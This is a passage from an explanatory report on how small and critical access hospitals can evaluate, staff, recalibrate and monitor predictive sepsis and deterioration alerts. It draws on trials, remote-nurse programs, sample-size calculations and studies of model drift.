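All the differences except the one in deaths were statistically significant. The difference in deaths could be chance, since the numbers are small.

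The third row is evidence that the pharmacist contributed to the benefit, because a pharmacist can speed up the delivery of a drug that a doctor has already ordered, which no prediction can do, however accurate. The trial can't completely separate the pharmacist's effect from the flag's, because patients in the comparison group had neither a visible flag nor a notified pharmacist. Training can't explain the difference, since the same trained staff treated both groups. If seeing some alerts made the staff more watchful with all patients, the trial would have understated the benefit.

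The trial also found no sign of overtreatment. Similar shares of the two groups got antibiotics (68% and 70%), diagnoses of *C. difficile* did not differ, and a blinded chart review found no unexpected harm.

A small hospital could easily copy some of this, such as the plain flag on a screen that staff already watch. The staffing is harder to copy. MetroHealth reports about 100,000 emergency department visits a year. The trial's 598 patients averaged about five a day, close to the 5.6 in the small hospital's example, but MetroHealth had ten times as many visits and a correspondingly larger staff. Its alerts were also more often worth answering, since about 40% of the patients in the trial went to intensive care.

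### Which other studies can show that alerts help?

Most research on these models measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts for emergency departments, found that only three of the 11 studies it covered also measured patient outcomes or treatment.

Random assignment is the best way to show that an alert caused an improvement. Hospitals often assign whole groups of patients instead of individuals, because an alert about one patient can influence how a nurse cares for the next. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of this kind in Thailand, and NEJM Journal Watch summarizes another that covered about 60,000 admissions.

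When researchers can't randomize, they can compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Patients who score 61 are nearly as sick as those who score 59, so if only the first group gets alerts, a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the response to those alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study alerts from Epic's Deterioration Index.

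Comparing patients before and after a tool's launch gives weaker evidence, because anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Both the COMPOSER study and an 11-hospital study of the Deterioration Index in New Jersey, described in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, have this limitation.

| Alert and place | What the study compared | Result |
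|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning sepsis alert, one Thai hospital | Groups assigned at random | 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, 60.1% without |
| Deterioration alert based on nurses' records, 74 units in two health systems | Units assigned at random | 0.55% died in hospital with the alert, 0.95% without |
| Epic Deterioration Index, four units of one academic hospital | Patients on either side of the threshold | Emergency calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests lower by 10.4 percentage points |
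| Kaiser's deterioration alert, 19 hospitals | Hospitals with the program and hospitals still waiting for it | Deaths within 30 days 16% lower after adjustment |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 11 hospitals | High-risk patients before and after | Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |
| COMPOSER, two emergency departments | Patients with sepsis before and after | 9.5% died, against a predicted 11.4% |

The COMPOSER result depends heavily on the prediction in the last row. Before the launch, 10.3% of the sepsis patients died, so the death rate actually fell by 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's estimate that the rate would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at the safety-net emergency department and not at the specialist one, which is mildly encouraging for poorer hospitals. But both departments belong to a large academic system with a strong interest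 in sepsis, and Boussina and colleagues call for tests in community hospitals and hospitals without strong IT.

The two studies of the Deterioration Index treat calls to the emergency team in opposite ways. The threshold study counted them among the bad outcomes, which fell. In New Jersey, calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, and the researchers present this increase as part of how the system worked. Both views make sense, since a call can mean that a patient has collapsed or that staff responded early. A hospital should therefore decide in advance whether it hopes to see more calls or fewer. A small hospital should also ask whether it has a team that could handle about 50% more calls.

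The best-known study in this field has a problem that bears directly on small hospitals. It examined TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to the review that covers the Thai trial. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics, there were fewer deaths in the group whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than in the rest.

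The study did not compare care with TREWS to care without it. A short-staffed team answers alerts late and may also give worse care for the same reason, so the results could partly reflect staffing. Freethink raised this objection with Roy Adams, one of the researchers, in *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Adams replied that the team had adjusted for as many factors as possible and that conditions such as workload had little influence on how clinicians responded. That is reassuring about those five hospitals, but it tells us less about a hospital where staffing varies from two nurses to one.

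A fairly crude alert can apparently help too. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes a trial at five Saudi hospitals of an alert based on qSOFA, the bedside score that the Tufts team used. The alert ran silently on 45 wards at first, and the researchers then made it visible to staff a few wards at a time, in random order. After statistical adjustment, deaths were somewhat lower when staff could see the alert. In its appraisal, Critical Care Reviews cautions that even a worthwhile reduction in deaths must be weighed against false positives and complications from antibiotics.

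Some good alerts change treatment without a clear effect on survival. In the Thai trial, the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46 because the hospital was already fast. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* reports that in the two children's emergency departments with the vendor's model, antibiotics came ten minutes sooner and deaths among sepsis patients fell from 6% to 4%. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, even with 1,855 sepsis cases. A hospital with 90 cases a year would have too few to detect a change of that size on its own.

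Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a randomized trial that should provide better evidence. It is testing a sepsis score and a deterioration score at eight Maryland hospitals, including ones in the small towns of Easton and La Plata. The trial began in February 2026 and is due to finish collecting its main data in December 2027. Its main outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a score rises, so it should at least show whether they respond.

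### Can nurses somewhere else answer the alerts?

If a small hospital has nobody free to check alerts, nurses elsewhere can do it. Kaiser's program is the best-studied example. Its model predicts the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 12 hours, and triggers an alert when that risk reaches 8%. Ward staff never see the alert. A remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and, if necessary, contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurse then checks that the staff follow through.

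Kaiser chose a threshold that produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients but missed about half of the deteriorations. The model may be the right choice because staff could properly respond to every alert it sent, even though its miss rate would look mediocre in an accuracy study.

According to Kaiser Permanente (2020), 15.8% of patients who reached the threshold died within 30 days at hospitals with the program, compared with 20.4% at hospitals without it. After adjusting for how sick the patients were, the gap shrank to the 16% in the table. Only the first three hospitals joined in random order, so the study is weaker than a randomized trial but stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

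Kaiser's rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no patients of their own. That arrangement would be impractical at a 25-bed hospital. Even with every bed full, it would get about five alerts a week at Kaiser's threshold, and keeping one nurse free at all hours takes more than four full-time nurses.

The remote half of the job is much easier to share. According to AONL's *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts*, remote nurses at UCHealth in Colorado each watch up to 500 patients. That many patients would fill 20 hospitals of 25 beds. Bedside staff previously answered the alerts themselves, and many of the alerts were false. UCHealth set up its remote center in 2015 to support smaller community hospitals as they joined the system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The 2021 Innovator Awards First-Place Winning Team*.

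AHRQ PSNet's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023) describes how WellSpan Health, an American system with eight hospitals, began with a team of nurses on site. Patients did better at first, but the nurses gradually took on other duties and the gains did not last. WellSpan then set up a remote team, which worked 24 hours a day and needed fewer than half as many staff.

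In the last year of a 28-month study at four WellSpan hospitals, the median monthly death rate among sepsis patients was 5.29%, compared with an expected 7.75%. The share of patients who got the full recommended treatment rose from about 50% to about 90%. The team that built the program reported these figures, and the study had no comparison hospitals. WellSpan's alert used preset limits for vital signs and lab results, so its success is stronger evidence for the value of the nurses than for the value of AI.

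The program in the AACN article is closer to what a small hospital could afford. It started at a 100-bed community hospital and used critical care nurses who were on light duty while recovering from injuries. Software picked out the 50 patients at highest risk from about 500, and a remote nurse reviewed their charts. The same group of nurses later covered about 800 beds. But the program guarantees screening only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., when a hospital is least likely to be short of staff.

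A remote nurse can't draw blood or notice that a patient's skin has turned gray, so someone at the hospital still has to go to the bedside. These programs also all serve hospitals within one system. WellSpan advises others to put every hospital on the same EHR first, which an independent hospital can't do without a partner.

Independent hospitals can buy telemedicine, but their staff may not use it. The Rural Telehealth Research Center's *Research Alert* (2017) reports that rural emergency departments rarely used telemedicine for sepsis, and that a dedicated campaign raised use only modestly. It also warns that software that recommends remote consultations too often will itself cause alarm fatigue.

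### Have small hospitals changed their alerts or switched them off?

A few hospitals have described changing alerts that didn't suit them. WellSpan turned off its alerts for the period right after surgery, when a healthy patient's vital signs can resemble sepsis. The 100-bed hospital in the AACN article took the screening away from its bedside nurses. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers a 285-bed community hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up alert based on SIRS and signs of organ failure.

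None of these is a critical access hospital, and no published study appears to describe one that adapted or abandoned a predictive sepsis alert. Some probably have, but writing a paper about it takes months, so the hospitals with the fewest staff are the least likely to publish one.

There also appears to be no documented case of one of these alerts harming a patient at a small hospital. This is weak evidence of safety, since hardly anyone has looked. MetroHealth checked for harm and found none, but it had pharmacists ready to respond. Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, and these are nearly all of the flagged patients at a hospital where sepsis is rare.

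The claim that alerts are riskier at small hospitals is an inference from false alarm rates and staff numbers. Those figures are enough to calculate the staff time wasted on false alarms, but they are much weaker evidence about injuries and deaths. Nobody has measured how a tired nurse responds to the fourth false alarm of the week, and the harm to patients depends on that response.

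## Can a small hospital test and adjust a model on its own patients?

A small hospital can find out within weeks how many alerts a sepsis model would send, and within a few months how many would be false. It may need years to find out how many sepsis cases the model misses, because it has few cases to test on. Having so few cases also makes it hard to correct the model's predicted risks.

### How does a local test work?

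The hospital has to define the outcome before anyone looks at the model's scores. For a sepsis alert, this means choosing a definition such as Sepsis-3 and deciding how long before onset an alert counts as correct and how to count patients transferred to another hospital for intensive care. The hospital should also write down which results would make it reject the model, because a team that has spent months installing software can easily find excuses for a mediocre result.

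The model then runs in silent mode on live patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists what a hospital can measure in this period: how well the model ranks patients, its calibration, the number of alerts, its accuracy at each threshold, and differences between groups of patients. The hospital can also use the first weeks to catch empty fields and wrong units. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how teams run them.

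Next, someone has to check the computer's list of sepsis cases against patients' charts. Dutta and colleagues checked theirs by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. If 0.9% of a hospital's visits involve sepsis, a random sample of 35 visits has a 73% chance of including no sepsis cases. But a small hospital has few enough cases that its staff can read the chart for every one. At 90 cases a year and 20 minutes per chart, reviewing six months of cases would take 15 hours. Staff should also read the charts of patients who died or went to a larger hospital without meeting the sepsis definition, since some of them may have had untreated sepsis.

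The hospital can then choose a threshold based on how many alerts its staff can answer. If they can answer two a day and the hospital has 33 visits a day, as each of Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals does, it would set the threshold at the score that only 6% of visits reach. A month of silent scores, from about 1,000 visits, is enough to find that score. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity across Mass General Brigham would produce about seven alerts a day at this hospital.

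Setting the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle also makes it more stable, because the number of alerts depends on every patient's score, while the balance of sensitivity and specificity depends heavily on the few patients who have sepsis. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* that a threshold based on a purely statistical rule would differ in another sample from the same population.

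The hospital still has to judge whether the correct alerts justify the false ones. Statisticians use a measure called net benefit. They divide the number of false alerts by the number of false alarms staff would accept to catch one case, then subtract the result from the number of correct alerts. The critical access hospital in the earlier example had 72 correct alerts and 1,982 false ones a year. If its staff would accept 50 false alarms to catch one case, the net benefit is 72 − 1,982 ÷ 50, or about 32 cases. If they would accept only 20, it is about −27, and the hospital would be better off without the alert. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's model had a net benefit only when the calculation gave false alarms little weight.

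Checks on subgroups of patients rely on even fewer cases. If 10 of the hospital's 90 cases are nursing home residents and the model catches 8 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could easily be 25 points below the observed 80%. The hospital can still compare groups by how often the alert fires and how many of the model's inputs are blank, because those figures draw on every patient, not just the cases.

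Finally, the hospital has to decide whether to turn the alert on. Poursoltan and colleagues say it could instead recalibrate the model, change the threshold or the patients covered, test for longer, or defer the launch. A silent test can't show whether patients would do better with the alert, because nobody responds to it during the test.

### How many cases are enough?

The usual rule of thumb is that a test needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*).

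Over five and a half months, Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition and 31 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. If the cases were split evenly, each hospital would need about 11 months to reach 100 cases under Sepsis-3 and about three years under the Adult Sepsis Event.

The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of sepsis cases. If *s* is the observed sensitivity and *n* the number of cases, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*). For an observed sensitivity of 80%, this gives:

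| Sepsis cases in the test | Margin of error, either way | Wait at one hospital, Sepsis-3 | Wait at one hospital, Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 points | 2 months | 5 months |
| 31 | 14 points | 3 months | 11 months |
| 51 | 11 points | 6 months | 18 months |
| 100 | 8 points | 11 months | 3 years |
| 246 | 5 points | 2 years | 7 years |

Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a margin of 5 points or less, shown in the last row of the table. By the time a small hospital had collected enough cases to reach that margin, its patients, its software and possibly the model itself would have changed. Choosing the definition that includes more cases shortens the wait, but the extra cases are useful only if the alert should flag those patients.

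The simple formula is also unreliable for small samples. Whittle and colleagues describe a correction that adds two successes and two failures to the count before calculating the interval. For a hospital whose model caught 12 of 15 sepsis cases, the corrected interval is 51% to 96%, so the model might be missing anywhere from 4% to 49% of patients with sepsis.

Other measures take far less time to estimate. The margin of error for PPV depends on the number of alerts, and the small hospital in the example has 2,054 a year. After three months, it would have about 514 alerts, of which 18 would be correct. That is a PPV of 3.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for planning staff time.

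A small hospital can also estimate the AUROC fairly precisely from few sepsis cases, because the calculation compares each patient who has sepsis with thousands who don't. At the two critical access hospitals, the 102 Sepsis-3 cases gave an AUROC of 0.89 (95% interval 0.86–0.92). With the 31 Adult Sepsis Events, the interval widened only to 0.82–0.94.

Calibration is the most demanding property to test. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts deterioration in Covid-19 patients. Each test had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the measured rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. Tests this small would have led some hospitals to adjust a model that needed no correction.

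Riley and colleagues therefore replace the rule of thumb with a calculation for each model and setting. It finds the sample needed to measure four things precisely, and the largest of the four is the minimum for the study. For the Covid-19 model, the requirements were:

| Measure | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Ratio of observed to predicted cases | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 949 |
| AUROC | 347 |
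| Net benefit, at a threshold of 30% | 407 |

About 408 of the 949 patients would deteriorate, four times as many as the rule of thumb requires. The calculation depends on assumptions about how common the outcome is and how widely the predicted risks vary. If patients' predicted risks are more alike, the slope is harder to measure and the sample has to be larger. A hospital with a fixed amount of data can run the calculation in reverse to estimate how precise its test will be before spending money on it.

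A small hospital can realistically check only one part of calibration, the ratio of observed to predicted cases. The formula behind Riley's criterion implies that this ratio has a standard error of √((1 − incidence) ÷ number of cases) on the logarithmic scale. If a model predicts 51 sepsis cases and 51 occur, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.31, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the model overstated risk by a fifth. But it would notice an almost fourfold overstatement, as in the earlier example, where a patient's stated risk was 20% and the actual risk was 5.3%.

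### What does recalibration do?

The standard way to fix such an error is Platt's method, which the computer scientist John Platt published in 1999. It passes every predicted risk through one formula:

log-odds of the corrected risk = α + β × log-odds of the model's risk

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a risk of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. A program estimates α and β from past patients whose outcomes are known. If the estimates are α = −1.5 and β = 1, this patient's corrected log-odds are −2.89, a risk of 5.3%.

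α moves all the risks up or down, while β changes their spread. With α = 0 and β = 0.8, a risk of 90% falls to 85% and a risk of 1% rises to 2.5%. This corrects a model whose predictions are too extreme.

A hospital with few cases can leave β at 1 and estimate only α, so that the total number of predicted cases matches the number observed. An estimate from 51 cases could still be off by about 30%, but that is much smaller than a fourfold error.

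Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as β is positive, so an alert at 20% before recalibration flags exactly the same patients as an alert at 5.3% afterward. If staff see only a flag, the hospital can get the same result by moving the threshold instead. Recalibration is useful when staff see the risk as a percentage, or when the hospital wants a given threshold to mean the same risk as it does elsewhere.

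### A readmission score at three Tennessee hospitals

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether small hospitals can recalibrate a model. It examines the LACE+ index, which predicts whether a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The index was already in use at a Middle Tennessee network of one urban academic hospital and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural counties. The data ran from August 2021 to December 2024, with one prediction per admission.

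| | Main hospital | Rural hospital 1 | Rural hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions in 2024 | 46,135 | 4,673 | 1,584 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Predictions needed to recalibrate | 14,244 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
| Predictions available, yearly average for 2021–2023 | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |

The main hospital had three times as much data as it needed. The first rural hospital had 19% of its requirement and the second had 6%. The averages slightly understate the rural hospitals' data because both had few predictions in 2021. Even at their 2024 rates, the first would need about three and a half years to collect enough data and the second almost ten. Both would have fallen short even with every prediction from all four years.

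These requirements are much larger than the 949 patients in the Covid-19 example. One likely reason is that the LACE+ index separates patients poorly. A model with an AUROC of 0.63 tends to predict similar risks for most patients, which makes the calibration slope hard to measure.

Brown and colleagues then recalibrated the index by Platt's method, trying data from four sources. They estimated α and β on one year's patients and tested the result on a later year's. Recalibrating with the main hospital's own data worked well there, giving an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 1.05. The same correction produced worse calibration at the rural hospitals.

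Pooling the data of all three hospitals gave a nominally large enough sample but hardly helped the rural hospitals, because the main hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the data. Suppose the main hospital's patients need no correction and those at the second rural hospital, with 2% of the data, need a correction of α = −1. The pooled estimate will be close to −0.02, which leaves the rural hospital's error almost entirely uncorrected.

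Using each rural hospital's own data improved calibration but made the results more variable. The researchers also tried oversampling, which means randomly copying a hospital's patient records until the sample reaches the required size. They report that this worked at the first rural hospital but not at the second, where each patient would have appeared about 17 times on average.

The success at the first hospital is odd, because copying patients adds no information about new patients. If every patient appears five times, Platt's method gives exactly the same α and β as before. Copying patients at random only adds some noise, so a hospital shouldn't count on it to make up for missing data.

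The shortfall also doesn't rule out improving a model with local data. The sample sizes come from Riley's criteria, which concern how much data a team needs to measure a model's performance precisely. A correction can improve a model even when there is too little data to measure its performance that precisely. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate method for calculating the sample size needed to develop or update a model, and it would be useful to repeat the Tennessee calculation with it.

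### When did local, copied and synthetic data help?

Brown and colleagues also ran a simulation on intensive care records from the eICU database. They merged hospitals of similar size into four groups per region, trained a model on the group of largest hospitals to predict death, and recalibrated it for the other three. They trained and recalibrated the model on patients from 2014 and tested it on patients from 2015.

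Besides copying patients, they tried synthetic data, which are program-generated records of invented patients that resemble real ones. One program, CTGAN, trains two neural networks against each other. One network generates patient records, and the other classifies records as real or generated. Another program, TVAE, learns to compress records and rebuild them with some variation. The third, a Gaussian copula, is a simpler statistical model of how the variables are related. For the results below, they trained each program on all four groups in a region and then used it to generate patients for one of them.

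The table covers the four smaller-hospital groups that had too little data by Riley's criteria. Each number is the distance from perfect calibration, √(intercept² + (slope − 1)²), so lower is better.

| Data used to recalibrate | Northeast 1 | Northeast 2 | Northeast 3 | South 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group's only | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| All groups pooled | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
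| Own data | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Own data, copied | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic, CTGAN | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Synthetic, TVAE | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic, Gaussian copula | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.40 | 1.09 |

Recalibrating on a group's own data gave the best result in the table for all three northeastern groups, although none of them had much more than half of the required sample. Duplicating that data changed almost nothing, as one would expect. But in the South, the main group's correction was already good, and recalibrating on the small group's own data made the error almost four times as large. Of the synthetic-data methods, CTGAN did best there, but its error was still nearly twice that of keeping the main group's correction.

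None of the three synthetic methods was best in any column, although Brown and colleagues report that a mixture of synthetic and copied patients worked best for the third northeastern group. The Gaussian copula was worse than the main group's correction every time. A generator trained on few deaths from a hospital has little to learn from, and it can repeat the same mistake across thousands of synthetic patients.

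In a second version of the simulation, the researchers picked individual hospitals at random instead of merging them. TVAE was narrowly the best option for three of the six smaller hospitals, and the hospital's own data was best for the other three. At one southern hospital, using its own data gave an error of 0.58, compared with 1.17 to 2.87 for the synthetic methods. The paper's abstract calls synthetic data from neural networks the most effective way to improve calibration, but the results in its tables are much less favorable.

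The tables cover 12 smaller groups or hospitals across both versions and both regions. A correction based on pooled data beat the main site's correction for all 12, and one based on each one's own data beat it for 11. Own data beat pooled data for nine. Pooling was therefore safer, but local data usually worked better. But no single site dominated the pool here as the main hospital did in Tennessee, so this was an easier test of pooling.

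Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the northeastern groups also had too few patients for a reliable test, so small differences in the table mean little. The outcome was death in intensive care, which is far more common than sepsis at a critical access hospital.

### Can a hospital borrow cases from elsewhere?

A small hospital that belongs to a large system can let the system retrain the model for all its hospitals. This worked well for ranking patients at Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, but the Tennessee results suggest that calibration should be checked separately. Across all nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, predicted risk differed from observed risk by about five percentage points on average, while only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis by the definition used in training. The scores were therefore very poor estimates of percentage risk, though still useful for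 ranking patients.

A vendor can instead train a separate model for each hospital. Sun and colleagues did this at three German hospitals, using a tool they built that lets service engineers prepare the data, train the models and check them against minimum standards. The models did almost as well on live patients as on past records, with an average AUROC at discharge of 0.942 on live patients and 0.948 on past records. The hospital doesn't need data scientists on site, but it needs enough past records to train a model. The three hospitals supplied between 11 and 16 years of records, and a small hospital that has changed its EHR in that time may have only a few usable years.

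Independent hospitals could pool their data with similar hospitals. Ten hospitals, each with as many Sepsis-3 cases as the ones at Mass General Brigham, would together reach 246 cases in under three months, enough for a 5-point margin of error on sensitivity. No single hospital would dominate the results. To measure sensitivity and PPV, they wouldn't need to share patient records, since each could send four counts: patients with and without sepsis, flagged and not flagged. But the pooled results could look good even if the model fails at one hospital, so each would need to compare its own results with the group's.

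A hospital can use Bayesian statistics to combine its own cases with evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a model has caught 80% of sepsis cases at other small hospitals, and a new hospital gives this evidence the weight of 40 cases, 32 of them caught. The model then catches 9 of the hospital's first 15 cases, or 60%. The combined estimate is (32 + 9) ÷ (40 + 15), or 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 25 from the 15 cases alone. If the hospital gave the outside evidence the weight of 400 cases, the estimate would be 79%, and its own patients would barely affect the result.

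Choosing the weight is difficult. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* that simple borrowing assumes the new hospital is like a random draw from the earlier ones. That assumption doesn't hold for a remote 25-bed hospital if the earlier ones were academic centers. If the populations differ, someone has to adjust the evidence, often by asking experts how much.

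The example, which used the Covid-19 model's results from eight British regions, also shows how much variation an average can hide. On average, the observed rate of deterioration was within about 12 percentage points of the predicted rate. For a single new region, the plausible range was about 25 points in either direction. A hospital should use the single-region range when deciding how much to borrow, because it is only one place.

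Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together without sharing patient records. Each hospital sends out only the changes that its data make to the model. Brown and colleagues suggest it for networks whose main hospital has no right to see the satellites' records. It solves the privacy problem but not a shortage of cases, and a large hospital's data can dominate a federated model just as they dominate a pooled one. It also needs computing staff at every site. Brown and colleagues say that hospitals outside any network, or in a small network without the necessary computers, would need further work before they could use synthetic data.

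### What should a hospital do when no test can be conclusive?

A test with few cases can still catch a serious failure. Suppose that a hospital expects a model to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and decides in advance to reject it if it catches eight or fewer of the first 15. The chance of rejecting the model then depends on its true sensitivity at that hospital:

| True sensitivity | Chance that the hospital rejects the model |
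|---|---|
| 80% | 2% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 40% | 90% |

Such a hospital would very rarely reject a good model, and it would usually detect one that missed most of the cases. But it would probably accept a model with 60% sensitivity. The 15 cases would take about two months to collect under Sepsis-3, so skipping this test is hard to justify.

A hospital with few sepsis cases can also learn more from them by comparing the model with NEWS, the simple bedside score, on the same patients. Suppose the hospital sets NEWS to send as many alerts as the model. Of 51 sepsis cases, the model catches 12 that NEWS misses, and NEWS catches 3 that the model misses. If the two were equally good, a split this lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time. The hospital would have fairly good evidence that the model catches more cases than NEWS, though it still wouldn't know the model's exact sensitivity.

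A decision can also need less precision than a scientific estimate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated how many patients a London test of the Covid-19 model would need. Being 90% sure of measuring every aspect of performance precisely would take 1,181 patients. Dropping the requirement for the calibration slope would reduce this to 522, and the larger study would add only 8.8% to the expected gain for patients. Being 90% sure of correctly choosing between treating nobody, treating everybody and following the model would take 306. But about 130 of those patients would deteriorate, so even this sample would be hard for a hospital with 90 sepsis cases a year to reach.

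If the model passes the test for serious failure, the hospital's decision depends mostly on evidence from other hospitals and on its own staffing. Turning on the alert is reasonable if the model has worked at several hospitals with similar patients, laboratories and transfer patterns, and if a named person can answer the alerts on every shift. The hospital should keep its existing sepsis screening so that patients the model misses are as likely to be noticed as before. It should also set a date to review the decision with more cases.

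If there is no such evidence or nobody to answer the alerts, deferring is the better choice. The hospital can leave the model in silent mode, which takes few extra resources once the software is running, and keep collecting cases.

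## How would a hospital notice that a model had got worse?

A small hospital could notice a broken data feed within days and a jump in alerts within a week or two, but it could take months or years to notice that a model was catching fewer sepsis cases. Its records of those cases can also be misleading, because staff may record an alert that led to timely treatment as a false alarm.

### Why models drift

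Drift is a change in a model's performance over time at one place. It can happen even if nobody touches the model.

A model can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, came to overstate the risk of death as surgery got safer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that linked harmful shifts in data to patients' ages, where patients had come from, new laboratory methods and the Covid-19 pandemic.

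Software updates can change the data a model receives. At Mass General Brigham, the software read a blank in the field for oxygen treatment as "room air". If an update moved that field, the model would keep producing scores, but it would treat every patient as breathing without extra oxygen.

A model can appear to get worse when only the way a hospital codes diagnoses has changed. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that calibration shifted over time for models of delirium and sepsis. The researchers suspect that the shift came from the labels, which were based on diagnosis codes. Their kidney injury model used labels based on lab values, which are less likely to change with coding policy.

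Finally, the vendor can change the model. A hospital that moved from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model to version 2 but kept a threshold as low as Michigan's old one could expect a very large number of alerts.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in the spring of 2020

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model produced as the pandemic began, with at most one alert counted per patient per day.

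| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients flagged each day | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the change. If everyone who stayed away had been too healthy to set off an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, and the share of patients flagged would have risen to only 14%. The share generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

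The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were very ill. Nurses still had to deal with those alerts. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

### A lower PPV from a model that ranked patients as well as before

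A drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret, as with a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict whether a patient will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed the model's scores for more than 5 million veterans a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, PPV fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for those from 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

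But the model's sensitivity was about 48% in both years. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the model always flags a tenth of patients, that drop alone would have lowered PPV to 14.4%.

Kolla and colleagues also found 19 inputs that had shifted in value or strongly affected the score, such as office visits and some lab results. Retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift. A change in the inputs is a reason to investigate, but not proof that the predictions have got worse.

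### When a good alert looks like a false alarm

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. When the model flags a patient, doctors can give fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the prediction looks wrong.

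Suppose such a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, blood pressure would fall in 30 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900. The hospital then turns on the alert, and treatment prevents 15 of the 30 cases among flagged patients.

| | Silent mode | Alert turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose blood pressure falls | 30 | 15 |
| Other patients whose blood pressure falls | 20 | 20 |
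| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns. If treatment had prevented all 30 cases, PPV and sensitivity would both be zero, and the hospital might switch off an alert that was working.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how large this error can be. When a model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and its positive predictive value about 65% too low.

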